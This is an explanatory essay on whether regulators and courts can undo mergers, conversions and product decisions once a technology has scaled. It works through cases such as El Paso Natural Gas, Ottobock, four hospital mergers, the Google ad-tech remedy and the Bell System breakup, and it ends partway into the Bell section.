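# Can courts and regulators undo institutional decisions after a technology has scaled?

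## What it means to reverse a decision, and why scale makes it harder

Courts and regulators sometimes have to decide whether to undo something a company or charity completed years earlier, such as a merger, a nonprofit's conversion into a business, or the sale of a product that millions of people now own. A reversal is an order or action that ends such a decision and restores the earlier state or something that serves the same purpose. Most countries with a competition or product-safety law give some public body the power to order one. It is less clear whether that power is still of much use once a technology has spread, and two outcomes from 2026 support opposite answers.

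Meta, the owner of Facebook, bought the AI startup Manus in the last days of 2025. The company that launched Manus began in China and later moved to Singapore (Fortune, 2025). In April 2026 Beijing ordered Meta to unwind the purchase, a deal worth more than $2 billion according to AsiaOne's *AI startup Manus to resume independent operations as deal with Meta unwinds* (2026). On 1 September Manus announced that it was independent again under its founders. The next day Leonie Brinkema, a federal judge in Virginia, let Google keep all of its advertising-technology business, although she had already found illegal monopolies in it. The Justice Department had sued Google in 2023 and had asked her to make it sell part of the business, according to ABC News' *Judge orders changes to Google's digital ads business* (2026).

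### The forms of relief

Divestiture is the forced sale or spin-off of a business or its assets. It is the usual structural remedy, meaning one that changes who owns what, and American courts treat it as the normal response to an illegal merger. The US government quoted the Supreme Court's reasons in its contribution to *Disentangling Consummated Mergers* (2022), an OECD discussion among competition authorities about undoing completed mergers. The Court called divestiture "simple, relatively easy to administer, and sure". A company that has sold a factory can no longer misuse it, so no one has to monitor how the company runs it.

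A conduct remedy sets rules for a company's behaviour without changing who owns its businesses. Brinkema chose this for Google. According to the Department of Justice (2026), the company must build links between its own advertising tools and those of rivals, share data and stop favouring itself in bidding. Someone must supervise such rules for as long as they last, and the rules work only if the supervisor can detect breaches. Government lawyers had warned the judge that Google could adjust its algorithms in ways "too difficult to detect", ABC News reported.

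A hold-separate order keeps an acquired business apart from its buyer while a court or agency decides what should happen to it. In September 2017 Ottobock, a maker of artificial limbs, bought a rival, Freedom Innovations. That December the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US competition law alongside the Justice Department, reached a hold-separate agreement with Ottobock that required it to run Freedom as a separate and viable business. A monitor and a manager oversaw Freedom, and a member of the FTC's compliance staff met with them regularly. If a company refuses such an agreement, the agency can ask a court for an injunction with a similar effect.

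Compensation leaves the decision in place and makes those who gained from it pay for what others lost. The plaintiffs in the Google case proposed a similar remedy, under which Google would have paid half its revenue from the two products at issue into an escrow account, partly to cover publishers' costs of switching to other tools. *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech* (Montoya, 2026) describes this as a surrender of monopoly gains.

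Recalls and bans apply to products. A recall is the return, repair, replacement or remote correction of units already sold. A ban stops further sale or use, but without a recall, units already sold mostly stay in people's homes and garages.

Who can order these measures varies. In the United States, the Justice Department has to persuade a federal court, while the FTC can try a case before its own administrative judge and order a divestiture itself, which the company can then appeal in court. State attorneys general and private parties can also sue over a merger, before or after it closes. Steves and Sons, a door manufacturer, won a divestiture from its supplier Jeld-Wen by suing. State attorneys general also protect charitable assets, meaning property that must legally be used for a charitable purpose. They can object to a nonprofit's conversion or sue over it, though a judge usually has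 to give the order. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration can order a carmaker to recall defective vehicles, although manufacturers begin most recalls themselves. In the European Union and China, an authority can order a deal unwound directly, and courts become involved only afterwards, if at all.

### When a reversal is meaningful

An order only begins a reversal. To judge whether it worked, we have to ask whether the order was carried out, whether it restored the earlier situation, and what harm occurred in the meantime.

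The plainest test of a reversal is execution, meaning whether the company did what the order required. The US case against El Paso Natural Gas, a pipeline company that had bought a competitor, took 17 years of litigation and eight trips to the Supreme Court before the divestiture happened. Recalls fail less visibly, when owners never bring the product in. The completion rate measures this as the share of recalled units that have been fixed or removed.

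Restoration means that the earlier state, or at least its function, has returned. An exact return is rare, and the law seldom requires one. In merger cases the aim is to restore competition, so a new owner can do as well as the old one if the business is strong enough. The FTC therefore rejected Ottobock's offer to sell only some of what it had bought. The commissioners thought the smaller package would not replace the lost competition, and they would have refused it even if it had brought market concentration close to its level before the merger.

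Interim harm is damage done between a decision and its reversal that the reversal does not repair, such as the higher prices customers paid, the competitor that gave up, or the driver killed by a faulty part. A hold-separate order reduces this harm but does not eliminate it. Ottobock argued that it had obeyed its hold-separate agreement and so had not harmed competition. The FTC answered that common ownership changes incentives even when two businesses are run separately. It also pointed to the three months before the agreement, when managers had told both sales teams that the companies were "aligned in our messaging". Because divestitures and conduct rules apply only to the future, compensation is the only form of relief that directly addresses interim harm, and many cases end without any.

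### What scale adds

Time and scale are separate obstacles to reversing a decision, though they usually occur together. It may be easier to undo a ten-year-old merger of two firms that still run separately than to withdraw a product that gained a hundred million users last spring.

A merger becomes harder to reverse as the buyer integrates the company it bought. The buyer moves engineers between teams, merges sales forces, drops duplicate products and joins up databases, until there is no separate business left to sell and someone has to build one. The order may then have to reach beyond the assets originally bought. In a case against the manufacturer Polypore, an appeals court let the FTC include a newly built plant so that the buyer of the divested business could compete. Even a few months of integration can leave ties to cut and data to delete. Lee (2026) reported in *Meta unwinds Manus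 AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny* that Meta had to cut operational and data-sharing ties with Manus. Manus told certain users that it would delete the data they had generated since 29 December 2025.

Customers arrange their own work around the product. Google told the court that the technology behind its advertising exchange handles, by its own estimate, 55 million requests a second and "absolutely has to keep working". Whatever the exact figure, some of the harm from a botched separation would fall on publishers who had no part in the illegal conduct. This argument is awkward for a court because customers depend most on a supplier when they have few alternatives, and that lack of alternatives is what the government complains of in a monopoly case.

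Investors, lenders and employees with shares also make commitments on the assumption that the decision will stand. In September 2025 another judge refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser. By the time of Brinkema's ruling a year later, shares in Google's parent company, Alphabet, had risen 45 percent, adding $1.3 trillion in wealth, according to ABC News. Some unknown part of that rise came from enthusiasm about AI, but everyone who bought shares during that year paid for a company that was still whole. Their expectations should carry little legal weight, since the Supreme Court has held that a merger remedy protects the public interest, not the violator's private interests. They matter more politically, because each year adds people with a reason to resist a reversal.

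Selling off an acquired firm restores at most one competitor. It does not bring back firms that closed in the meantime or start-ups that never found funding. Before the Jeld-Wen merger, the market had three vertically integrated competitors, which made a key component as well as the finished door. That market no longer existed when the court supervised the sale, and its special master worried that one of the bidders would weaken competition. The Justice Department told the court that when an illegal merger is many years old, a judge may need to order measures beyond divestiture.

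Decisions are also harder to reverse when a technology can be copied. A judge can order a company to sell a plant or switch off a server. But when a developer publishes an open-weight model, an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, copies pass to people whom the developer cannot identify and the judge cannot reach. The model would remain in use even if the developer fully obeyed an order to withdraw it. Similarly, engineers who learned a method from an acquired company still know it after the two companies are separated.

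### Legal brakes on late action

Some obstacles come from the law itself, such as limitation periods, which set deadlines for bringing claims. The US government told the OECD that no limitation period applies when federal agencies challenge a merger. Private plaintiffs seeking antitrust damages generally have four years to sue. A lack of apparent harm after a merger closes does not clear it, because a company that expects a lawsuit has good reason to behave well until the risk passes.

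Where no fixed deadline for suing applies, a defendant can plead laches, a doctrine that lets a court refuse relief to someone whose unreasonable delay harmed the defendant. Courts seldom accept this defense against the federal government when it acts for the public. In *California v. American Stores* (1990), the Supreme Court confirmed that states and private parties can seek divestiture of a completed merger, but it noted that laches may defeat a late private suit even when the federal government could still act. Scale strengthens the defense, because a company that has built more on a decision can more easily show that the delay hurt it.

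Estoppel prevents a person from going back on a statement that someone else reasonably relied on. A company that reported its merger and heard no objection will naturally feel that it has permission. American law rules out most of that argument. Companies must report large mergers and wait before closing them, but the agencies do not "clear" or "approve" mergers, and the premerger notification statute leaves the agencies free to sue later. In 2017 the Justice Department sued Parker-Hannifin, an industrial manufacturer, over a merger the department had let pass, after third parties complained about it. The company agreed to a divestiture. Such cases are rare. In 2020 the legal scholar Menesh Patel counted at least four since 2001. An official who has signed a settlement in return for promises is in a weaker position than one who stayed silent, because the company can point to a bargain.

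A stay suspends an order while a higher court hears the appeal. American judges consider how likely the appeal is to succeed, whether the company would suffer harm without a stay that no later ruling could repair, how a stay would affect others, and where the public interest lies. A forced sale is hard to undo, so a company facing one can readily argue that the harm would be irreparable. If the judge grants the stay and no hold-separate order is in force, integration continues and interim harm accumulates.

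Judges also weigh disruption. Divestiture is an equitable remedy, so the court has discretion over whether to grant it. In merger cases, the Supreme Court has said that once the government proves a violation, doubts about the remedy should be resolved in its favour. A judge has more latitude when a monopoly did not come from an illegal merger. Brinkema found a sale of Google's exchange "neither realistic nor needed", according to TechSpot's *A judge ruled Google broke antitrust law*, and thought that AI might transform the industry before a long breakup was complete. She also counted the lack of a committed buyer against the government, although Montoya points out that interested companies had testified that they could not commit before examining the business. However, Constantin (2026), in *A US court says Google keeps its ad exchange*, reported that the European Commission looked at the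 same conduct and concluded that only a sale of part of Google's services would fix it.

### The Collingridge dilemma

All these obstacles would matter less if authorities could act early. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, explained why they often cannot. While a technology is young, a government could control it but does not know enough about its harmful effects to justify doing so. Later the effects are plain, but in Collingridge's words "control has become costly and slow". He gave the example of the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people built and used cars, but impossible to foresee the air pollution or the lead in petrol. Today those harms are known, but it is hard to change how people build and use cars. In *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, Croy (1996) follows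 Collingridge in attributing this rigidity to interdependence, since changing one developed technology requires changing many others that have grown up around it.

Collingridge thought better forecasting was hopeless. He advised decision makers to prefer choices that are easy to correct, where mistakes can be found quickly and cheaply and the damage is small and soon repaired. He admitted that this flexibility is expensive. Croy objects that deciding how much flexibility to pay for requires an estimate of how often mistakes will happen and how bad they will be, and Collingridge says nobody has that foresight. In 1908, no one could have estimated the cost of monitoring exhaust fumes. Croy concludes that some effects are easier to predict than others (the effects of an electric car in 1990 were far easier to forecast than those of a car in 1908) and that developers should keep some correctable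 options among those they pursue, but not require every option to be correctable.

The objection is a good one against a general theory of technology, but it has less force when applied to decisions about ownership. An agency can estimate fairly well what it costs to keep two companies apart for a year: the monitor's fees, staff time and some postponed savings. Unlike the spread of a technology, a merger or a conversion also has a date, a set of documents and named parties, so an authority knows exactly which act it would be undoing.

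Experience since 1980 has also made the dilemma look less severe. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, restates it as a tension between knowledge and control, and finds that gaining one does not always mean losing the other. If a new machine causes harm in a familiar way, such as by emitting a known pollutant, regulators can act before they understand the machine. Nuclear power and civil aviation were hard to analyse in advance, but a limited number of competent operators ran them with layers of backup, and their safety record is far better than critics in the 1970s expected. Harder cases include risks that arise through a newly discovered mechanism or depend on how people respond to an innovation, and technologies whose capabilities are broad and poorly defined.

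Even in the easier cases, regulation tends to arrive late. Millions of polluting cars were on the road before anyone began to clean them up, and advocates of control often lost their first attempt or two because an industry with a stake in the technology had already formed. The article counts this pattern of lagging and catching up as a success only if no natural system collapses or changes irreversibly during the delay.

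## Completed mergers: from El Paso Natural Gas to the hospital cases

Mergers ought to be among the easier decisions to undo, and American agencies have often tried to undo them. Until the late 1970s, no general law required companies to announce a merger in advance, and most merger lawsuits concerned deals that had already closed. The government won many of these suits, but divestiture often took so long that little competition remained to restore. The best-known example is the El Paso Natural Gas pipeline case.

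### El Paso Natural Gas

Before 1954, El Paso Natural Gas was the only company that brought gas into California from other states. That year a new company, Pacific Northwest Pipeline, got federal permission to build a line from the San Juan Basin in New Mexico to Washington State, and service began in 1956. Pacific Northwest also hoped to sell gas in California but never succeeded. Even so, Southern California Edison, an electric utility, won a lower price and other concessions while the two companies were negotiating, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado in *United States v. El Paso Natural Gas Company* (1972). The competition at stake in the case was therefore the threat of a new supplier, which is harder to restore than a factory or a chain of shops.

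El Paso first offered to buy Pacific Northwest in December 1955, but Pacific Northwest refused. A later offer to exchange shares worked, and by May 1957 El Paso held 99.8 percent of the stock. The Justice Department sued that July under Section 7 of the Clayton Act, which forbids acquisitions whose effect "may be substantially to lessen competition". El Paso asked the Federal Power Commission, which then regulated interstate pipelines, for permission to take over Pacific Northwest's assets as well as its stock. The commission agreed, and the companies merged on the last day of 1959, while the antitrust case was still awaiting trial.

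In 1962 the Supreme Court set aside the commission's approval because the commission should have waited for the trial court to rule. The trial court then ruled for El Paso, but in 1964 the Supreme Court reversed that ruling and ordered divestiture "without delay". The Court noted that El Paso had known of the antitrust charge almost from the start of its merger plans. The divestiture took another ten years.

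The government itself caused some of that delay. The Justice Department agreed on a divestiture plan with El Paso, but the Supreme Court rejected it in 1967 because the plan would not have created a company able to compete in California. The Court also let California, Edison and a gas distributor join the case, and sent it to a different judge. The new judge, Chilson, heard from 22 intervenors and nine would-be buyers, and in 1968 he chose Colorado Interstate, an established pipeline company, as the buyer. Under his plan, the new company would have given El Paso five million shares of its preferred stock and taken on about $170 million of El Paso's debt.

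Utah, the only party that had appealed, asked to withdraw its appeal, and both the federal government and California supported the request. One of the few objectors was William Bennett, a lawyer who had earlier represented California and now appeared as a "consumer spokesman". The U.S. Supreme Court, in *Utah Public Service Commission v. El Paso Natural Gas Co* (1969), kept the case anyway and rejected Chilson's plan. It wanted a cash sale that cut every financial tie between the companies, and a new division of gas reserves that would put the new company in the position Pacific Northwest had held before the merger. The majority also noted that, after twelve years, El Paso had a firmer hold on California, another out-of-state supplier had entered, perhaps taking the place Pacific Northwest would have had, and applications for more pipelines were pending. Justice Harlan, dissenting, thought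 California's gas consumers were unlikely ever to get the benefits for which the government had sued in 1957.

He was right, though partly because of a gas shortage that no one in the case controlled. In the hearings of 1967 and 1968, the parties had assumed that a competent buyer could find enough gas to enter California. By June 1972, when Chilson issued his next decree, gas was short across the country. Neither El Paso nor any of the bidders had any to spare for new demand in California, and Chilson found that competition among suppliers for that demand "no longer exists". A sale soon after the 1964 ruling would have given the new company several years to compete for customers before the shortage, though we can't know whether it would have won any.

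Chilson also lost his preferred buyer because of the delay. He had chosen Colorado Interstate again, with Apco as a second choice in case the Supreme Court objected. Within weeks another company, Coastal States, acquired about 48 percent of Colorado Interstate's shares. Chilson could have held new hearings on whether Colorado Interstate was still suitable, but he decided the case had gone on long enough and gave the business to Apco. The Apco group had run a small gas business in Alaska since 1967 and had never operated a federally regulated interstate pipeline.

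El Paso finally transferred its northwestern division to a new company, Northwest Pipeline Corporation, in February 1974, according to the Alaska State Library's *ANGTS Companies*. The decree covered the pipeline system, its customer contracts and a share of the gas reserves. Apco was to buy 20 percent of the shares and control the rest through a voting trust for up to five years. Restrictions were meant to keep El Paso's shareholders and managers out of the new company. Chilson also divided El Paso's old, low-interest debt between the two businesses. Borrowing at 1972 rates instead would have cost the new company between $38 million and more than $60 million extra over 20 years, which its gas customers would have paid. In January 1975, the court relaxed one term and let El Paso keep shares in a gas-production company that it had originally been required to give up (*United States v. El Paso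 Natural Gas Company*, 1975).

The divested business survived. According to Williams (2026), the energy company that bought its parent in 1983, the system has grown from 1,500 miles to nearly 4,000 and crosses six Western states, none of which is California. El Paso received market value for what it gave up, but the decree provided no payment to Californians for the years without a competitor.

### The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act

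The US government told the OECD that El Paso was a "not untypical" case. In 1969 the economist Kenneth Elzinga examined 39 divestiture orders for mergers from before 1960 and found that 35 of them failed to set up an independent competitor in good time. Another economist, R. Rogowsky, looked at 104 orders issued between 1969 and 1980 and rated over 80 percent as unsuccessful. In both samples the average divestiture came more than five years after the merger.

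Davidson and Licker (1999), in *A Study of the Commission's Divestiture Process*, an FTC staff report, connect these results with congressional testimony from the 1970s. Thomas Kauper of the Justice Department told senators that after a merger "[a]ssets may be scrambled", key employees may leave and customers may drift away. A company under a divestiture order also has a reason to stall, since it keeps the profits of the merger until the sale. Davidson and Licker add that a glass furnace becomes inoperable once it cools, so if the merged company switches off a spare one, the eventual buyer has to rebuild it. Other businesses depend on unwritten routines, and even the former employees may not realise which of these mattered.

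Congress responded with the Hart-Scott-Rodino Antitrust Improvements Act of 1976, which changed the timing of merger challenges but not the grounds for them. Companies planning a deal above a certain size (the main threshold was $126.4 million in 2025) must notify both federal agencies and wait before closing, usually for 30 days. If officials see a possible problem, they can issue a "second request" for documents and data. The companies must then supply the material and normally wait another 30 days. They remain separate competitors during the wait, and the agency can seek an injunction before there is a merged company to break up.

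The Act also gave the agencies more bargaining power. A company that wants to close its deal may agree to sell overlapping businesses first, and most merger divestitures now come about this way. Others abandon the deal, as happened 14 times in 1979 after the FTC asked for more information. The early settlements were fairly loose. The FTC's eight orders in fiscal 1979 required ten divestitures and gave companies more than 16 months on average to complete them. Three were late, and only one of the ten businesses had to be kept separate in the meantime. The agency later began using trustees who could sell the assets if the company didn't. It also added "crown jewel" clauses, which let a trustee offer a larger package if no one bought the original one.

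A merger can still be challenged after the waiting period expires, as Parker-Hannifin's was. Chicago Bridge & Iron, an engineering company, had also notified the agencies of its purchase, but still had to reorganise into two stand-alone divisions and sell one. Many smaller deals never go through the notification system. Between 2009 and 2013, such deals made up nearly 20 percent of the Justice Department's merger investigations, and almost a quarter of those investigations led to a challenge. So the Act reduced the number of completed mergers that courts and regulators might have to undo, but many remain.

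### How well divestitures have worked

Later studies of divestiture report much better results than Elzinga's, but most cover remedies agreed before a merger closed. Davidson and Licker reviewed 35 FTC orders from 1990 to 1994, which had produced sales to 50 buyers. FTC staff interviewed 37 of the buyers and judged that 28, about three-quarters, were running viable operations in the right market. Viability is a modest test, since a buyer can stay in business without competing as hard as the previous owner did. But voluntary acquisitions also fail often. In one study that Davidson and Licker cite, buyers regarded about a third of theirs as failures.

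The interviews suggested why some divestitures went wrong. Sellers tended to offer small packages of assets and propose weak buyers, which makes sense since they would soon compete with the buyer. FTC staff had been relying on buyers to notice what was missing, but the buyers often knew too little about the business to do so. Buyers of a whole operating business did better than those who got selected assets, such as a patent licence, a brand and a few machines.

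The FTC's second review, published in 2017, supported this last finding. It covered 89 orders from 2006 to 2012, and staff studied 50 of them closely through interviews and sales data. According to the FTC, every buyer of an ongoing business maintained or restored competition, but some buyers of selected assets did not, even when the agency had approved the buyer in advance. The American Action Forum's *Despite Success, Merger Remedies Face Increased Skepticism at Antitrust Agencies* reports a success rate of about 70 percent for selected assets in mergers that had not yet closed. Under a stricter test than in 1999, a remedy counted as a success if competition stayed at its premerger level or returned to it within two to three years, and as a "qualified" success if recovery took longer.

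Supermarkets provide a better check because researchers can follow individual stores and compare them with similar ones. In *Antitrust on Aisle Five*, Dong, Koh and colleagues (2026) identified 448 stores that companies had sold under FTC orders since 1990. They compared each with stores of similar age and size that belonged to other chains, in areas far enough away not to be affected by the sale. Over five years, total employment at the divested stores was on average 31 percent lower than the comparison suggested it would otherwise have been. Roughly half of the decline came from closures and the rest from smaller staffs at the surviving stores. After five years, the divested stores' survival rate was 20 percentage points below that of the comparison stores, or 27 points below if stores that returned to the merging companies are counted as exits.

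In confidential sales data for several of the deals, Dong and his co-authors also found that the chains had sold stores that were already weaker than the nearby ones they kept, and that several buyers had weaker stores of their own. In one deal with more than one buyer, stores sold to smaller buyers still had sales about a third lower ten years later, while those sold to larger buyers gained sales relative to the stores the seller had kept. Remodelling and other costs of changing hands mattered much less. The reforms that followed the 1999 study did not visibly help. Employment fell by an average of 28 percent after divestitures made before 2008 and 35 percent after later ones.

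These are bad results, but employment is an indirect measure of competition, since a store with fewer workers might still keep a rival's prices down. *Store Exit After Structural Merger Remedies in the U.S. Grocery Industry* (Shimamoto, 2026) found a smaller effect on closures. Exit rates were 3.1 to 5.5 percentage points higher after one year, compared with an average of about 13 points over the first year in the other study. Most of the studies of single divestitures that Dong and colleagues review, in industries from beer to airlines, concluded that competition had survived.

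Critics and defenders of merger remedies draw on the same record. Moss (2024), in *Fixing the Fix*, points to large divestitures that failed because the buyer could not or would not compete, including those in the Safeway-Albertsons and Sprint-T-Mobile mergers. In the Safeway-Albertsons case, Haggen, a chain with 18 stores, bought 146 more and filed for bankruptcy within months. The American Action Forum replies that the FTC's own review found success in about 80 percent of the orders it studied closely, and that an agency that refuses all settlements will block mergers that would have helped consumers. It also cites the T-Mobile merger as an example of how a package of assets can set up a new competitor, Dish. That example is weaker since 2025, when Dish's parent company agreed to sell much of its spectrum and moved its mobile customers onto other companies' networks. But one bad example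 does not refute the general argument, which is strongest where the seller gives up a complete business.

*Confronting Consummated Mergers* (Kwoka and Valletti, 2025) provides the most useful recent evidence on mergers that have already closed. It covers all 48 US enforcement actions against such mergers from 2001 to 2023. In 44 percent of cases the divested assets had left the market within two to four years. Only two of the 48 cases ended with a purely structural remedy. Most combined a divestiture with conduct rules, and the longer an agency had waited, the more likely it was to settle for conduct rules alone.

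| Study | What it covers | When the remedy came | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elzinga | 39 orders on mergers before 1960 | After closing | Independent competitor in good time | 35 failed |
| Rogowsky | 104 orders, 1969–1980 | Mostly after closing | Similar to Elzinga's | Over 80% unsuccessful |
| Davidson and Licker | 37 divestitures under orders from 1990–1994 | Mostly agreed before closing | Buyer viable in the market | 28 succeeded |
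| FTC, 2017 | 50 orders studied closely, 2006–2012 | Mostly agreed before closing | Premerger competition maintained or restored | 69% succeeded, another 14% with qualifications |
| Kwoka and Valletti | 48 actions, 2001–2023 | After closing | Divested assets still in the market after 2–4 years | Assets gone in 44% of cases |
| Dong and colleagues | 448 supermarkets | Agreed in advance | Survival and employment | Employment 31% lower over five years |

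The tests differ too much for a direct comparison of the percentages. The 44 percent is also a minimum estimate of failure, because assets can remain in a market without restoring competition, and Kwoka and Valletti could not measure whether the surviving ones did. But they also had no comparison group of similar businesses that had never merged, some of which would have closed anyway. Assets lasted more often when the agency had acted quickly, when an independent company bought them (instead of the original owner or a start-up), and when the companies had notified the agency of the merger in advance. Some of this may be a selection effect, because agencies can move fastest in the simplest cases, which might have turned out well even if the agency had been slower.

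### Acting before or after a merger

Agencies that review mergers face a version of Collingridge's dilemma. An agency that acts early has to rely on a prediction. If it waits, it will have evidence, but the remedy will cost more and may not work. Kwoka and Valletti use an economic model to examine when an agency should block a merger and when it should wait, citing the example of Facebook's purchase of WhatsApp, which the FTC allowed in 2014 and challenged years later. In their model, waiting makes sense only if the later remedy is effective and affordable. Otherwise, the agency should block more mergers at the start.

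A stripped-down version with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose a merger has a probability p of being harmful. A harmless merger produces benefits of B a year and a harmful one costs the public H a year, for T years in total. The agency can let the merger through, watch it for t years and, if it proves harmful, pay a cost C for a remedy that removes a fraction r of the remaining harm. Compared with blocking the merger, letting it through is worthwhile when

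(1 − p)BT > p[Ht + (1 − r)H(T − t) + C].

The left side is the expected benefit from a harmless merger. The right side consists of the harm before the agency acts, the harm that remains afterwards and the cost of the remedy.

Suppose a merger has a 40 percent chance of causing $20 million of harm a year for ten years, and otherwise brings $10 million of benefit a year over the same period. If it proves harmful, the agency acts after three years at a cost of $20 million. If the remedy removes all the remaining harm, allowing the merger is worth $28 million more on average than blocking it. If the remedy removes half, the two choices are equal. If it removes only a quarter, the public loses $14 million on average because the agency waited instead of blocking the merger, but the remedy is still worth ordering after three years because it prevents $35 million of harm for $20 million.

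The example also shows where defenders of remedies might disagree. If only 20 percent of such mergers are harmful, allowing this one is worth $43 million more than blocking it, even with the weakest remedy. Kwoka and Valletti expect harm to be more likely in concentrated markets and think agencies should be more suspicious of mergers there. They also think agencies should examine smaller deals than they do now, especially those by companies that make many acquisitions. The survival figures support their view of the quality of remedies, but do not show what proportion of the mergers that agencies allow are harmful, and the answer depends on that as well.

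### Ottobock and Freedom Innovations

The Ottobock case shows how much work a hold-separate agreement takes. Ottobock and Freedom Innovations were two of the most important US suppliers of artificial legs, including microprocessor-controlled knees. Their deal fell outside the notification rules, so the FTC had no waiting period and began investigating just after the deal closed.

Ottobock signed the agreement just before the FTC filed its complaint. Common ownership had already changed Freedom by then, so keeping the business as it was would not have been enough. Ottobock had to restore Freedom's services, locations, employees, products and operations. When the FTC appoints a monitor, it looks for someone who knows the industry and has no conflict of interest. As the government told the OECD, agreements like Ottobock's can take considerable staff time, and the FTC sometimes decides that one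 is not worth the effort.

In November 2019 the FTC ordered Ottobock to sell the whole Freedom business, including its knees and related foot products, but allowed exceptions for some foot products that a buyer might not need. The buyer, a French prosthetics company called Proteor, left some of those out. The FTC approved the sale in December 2020, a little over three years after the merger. Proteor later brought to market the Quattro, a microprocessor knee that Freedom had been developing when Ottobock bought it. This is about as good a result as undoing a completed merger is likely to produce, and it depended on there still being a separate business to sell.

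### Four hospital mergers

Between 2004 and 2013, the FTC challenged four hospital mergers under the same section of the Clayton Act, with very different remedies. The buyers were nonprofit systems, one of them acting through a public authority, so the cases did not involve the separate questions that come up when a for-profit chain buys a nonprofit hospital.

The earliest merger had the longest time to become established. Evanston Northwestern Healthcare, a hospital system north of Chicago, merged with Highland Park Hospital in January 2000. The FTC sued four years later. An administrative judge ordered a divestiture in 2005, but in August 2007 the FTC's commissioners decided against it, although they agreed that the merger was illegal and had raised prices. By then the hospitals had been together for more than seven years, and Evanston had invested in Highland Park and set up a heart-surgery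 programme there. The commissioners worried that separating the hospitals would put such improvements at risk. Instead, they ordered Evanston to offer insurers separate negotiating teams for the two parts of the system. Highland Park still belongs to the same system, which has since grown through another merger and is now called Endeavor Health.

ProMedica, the largest hospital system in Toledo, Ohio, asked for the same remedy, but the FTC refused. Before ProMedica took over St. Luke's Hospital in 2010, it agreed to keep the hospital separate while the FTC investigated. The FTC and the state of Ohio sued in early 2011 and obtained an injunction that extended this arrangement until the case was over. As a result, the FTC did not have to undo seven years of integration when it ordered a divestiture in 2012. The commissioners thought separate negotiating teams would be costly to monitor and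 less effective than a sale. A federal appeals court upheld the order in 2014, and St. Luke's became independent again in 2016.

A different St. Luke's, a hospital system based in Boise, Idaho, bought the Saltzer Medical Group, a large doctors' practice in nearby Nampa, on the last day of 2012. No hold-separate agreement or injunction protected Saltzer, but the FTC and the state sued within three months. In 2014 the trial judge rejected conduct rules and ordered a full divestiture, and the appeals court agreed in 2015. The quick lawsuit seems to have partly made up for the lack of a hold-separate agreement like the one in Ohio. Doctors can also move to a new owner more easily than a hospital can, though they can leave that owner just as easily.

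The Phoebe Putney case in Albany, Georgia, shows that suing before a merger closes is not always enough to undo it. The FTC sued in April 2011, before the local hospital authority had bought Palmyra, the only other hospital in the county, for Phoebe Putney to run. Lower courts dismissed the case, holding that state law shielded the public authority from antitrust claims. An appeals court lifted a temporary injunction in December 2011, and the deal closed that month. In February 2013 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the authority was not shielded. But Georgia requires a state certificate for a new hospital, and officials thought the area already had enough beds, so a buyer of Palmyra might not have been able to get one. The FTC settled in 2015 without a divestiture. Phoebe Putney agreed to give notice of certain future acquisitions and, for five years, not to oppose competitors' applications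 for certificates. Palmyra became part of Phoebe Putney's own hospital.

Neither divested competitor stayed independent for long. Saltzer left St. Luke's in 2017 with new outside backing. Intermountain, a Utah health system, bought it in 2020 and announced in January 2024 that it would close the group. In Ohio, the divested hospital, also named St. Luke's, joined McLaren, a Michigan system, in 2020. ProMedica's insurance company then ended its contracts with the hospital, and McLaren closed it in 2023.

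Those outcomes do not show that the courts were wrong to undo the mergers. St. Luke's in Ohio was already in financial trouble before 2010, which was one of ProMedica's arguments for buying it, and both businesses gave patients and insurers another option for several years. But a court that orders a divestiture usually judges a buyer or a newly independent business on its prospects at the time of the sale, and no one has a duty to keep the business open afterward.

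## The breakup of the Bell System

The Bell System, which ran most of the American telephone network, had worked as one organisation for generations when a court order split it in 1984. El Paso's pipelines and the Ohio hospital, by contrast, had been separate businesses before they merged. The breakup also reversed the government's 1956 decision to settle an antitrust suit against AT&T, the Bell System's parent company, and leave it whole. The 1982 decree that divided the company formally replaced that settlement.

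In 1974 the Bell System had about a million employees and revenue equal to 1.7 percent of US GDP, a larger share than Apple's in 2020 (Watzinger and Schnitzer, 2022, *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation*). Its local operating companies provided more than 85 percent of local telephone service, and its Long Lines division had about the same share of long-distance service. Western Electric, its manufacturing arm, had 82 percent of the equipment market, and Bell Laboratories, its research arm, had invented the transistor.

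### From the 1956 settlement to the 1982 decree

The Justice Department first sued in 1949 to make AT&T give up Western Electric. AT&T kept Western Electric under the 1956 settlement, but agreed to license its patents and stay out of every business except regulated communications. The settlement drew heavy public criticism, and the department's dissatisfaction with it contributed to a second suit, according to the Federal Judicial Center's *The Breakup of "Ma Bell"*.

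By then AT&T had a few small competitors. In 1968 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates interstate telephone service, ruled that customers could attach other manufacturers' phones to the network. The next year it let a new company, MCI, sell private lines between St. Louis and Chicago. MCI moved into ordinary long-distance service in 1974. The FCC tried to stop it, but a federal appeals court sided with MCI and later held that AT&T had to connect MCI's calls.

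AT&T did not have to connect long-distance competitors on equal terms, however. A long-distance call begins and ends on local lines, and AT&T owned most of those. Its local companies could charge MCI more than they charged Long Lines, and their switches could not give a competitor's calls the same treatment. Equipment makers had a similar complaint, because the local companies bought mostly from Western Electric.

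The government filed its second suit in November 1974 and asked the court to separate Western Electric and the local companies from AT&T. The case made little progress until Judge Harold Greene took it over in 1978. The trial opened in January 1981, days before Ronald Reagan became president, and several members of his cabinet wanted to drop the case. The Defense Department argued that a breakup would endanger military communications. William Baxter, the new head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, insisted on continuing. He thought AT&T could use steady profits from its regulated local service to subsidise its other businesses and undercut their competitors.

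That September, after hearing the government's side, Greene wrote that the evidence showed the Bell System had broken antitrust law "in a number of ways over a lengthy period of time". AT&T could still answer the evidence, but its executives now thought they would probably lose. The company settled in January 1982. It would give up its local companies but keep long distance, Western Electric and Bell Labs, which it considered more valuable. It would also be free to sell computers, which the 1956 settlement had prevented. Greene noted in *United States v. American Telephone & Telegraph Co* that he had received more than 600 comments on the proposal, many of them objections. He approved it with changes that August, and the companies separated on 1 January 1984.

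### Why the network could be divided

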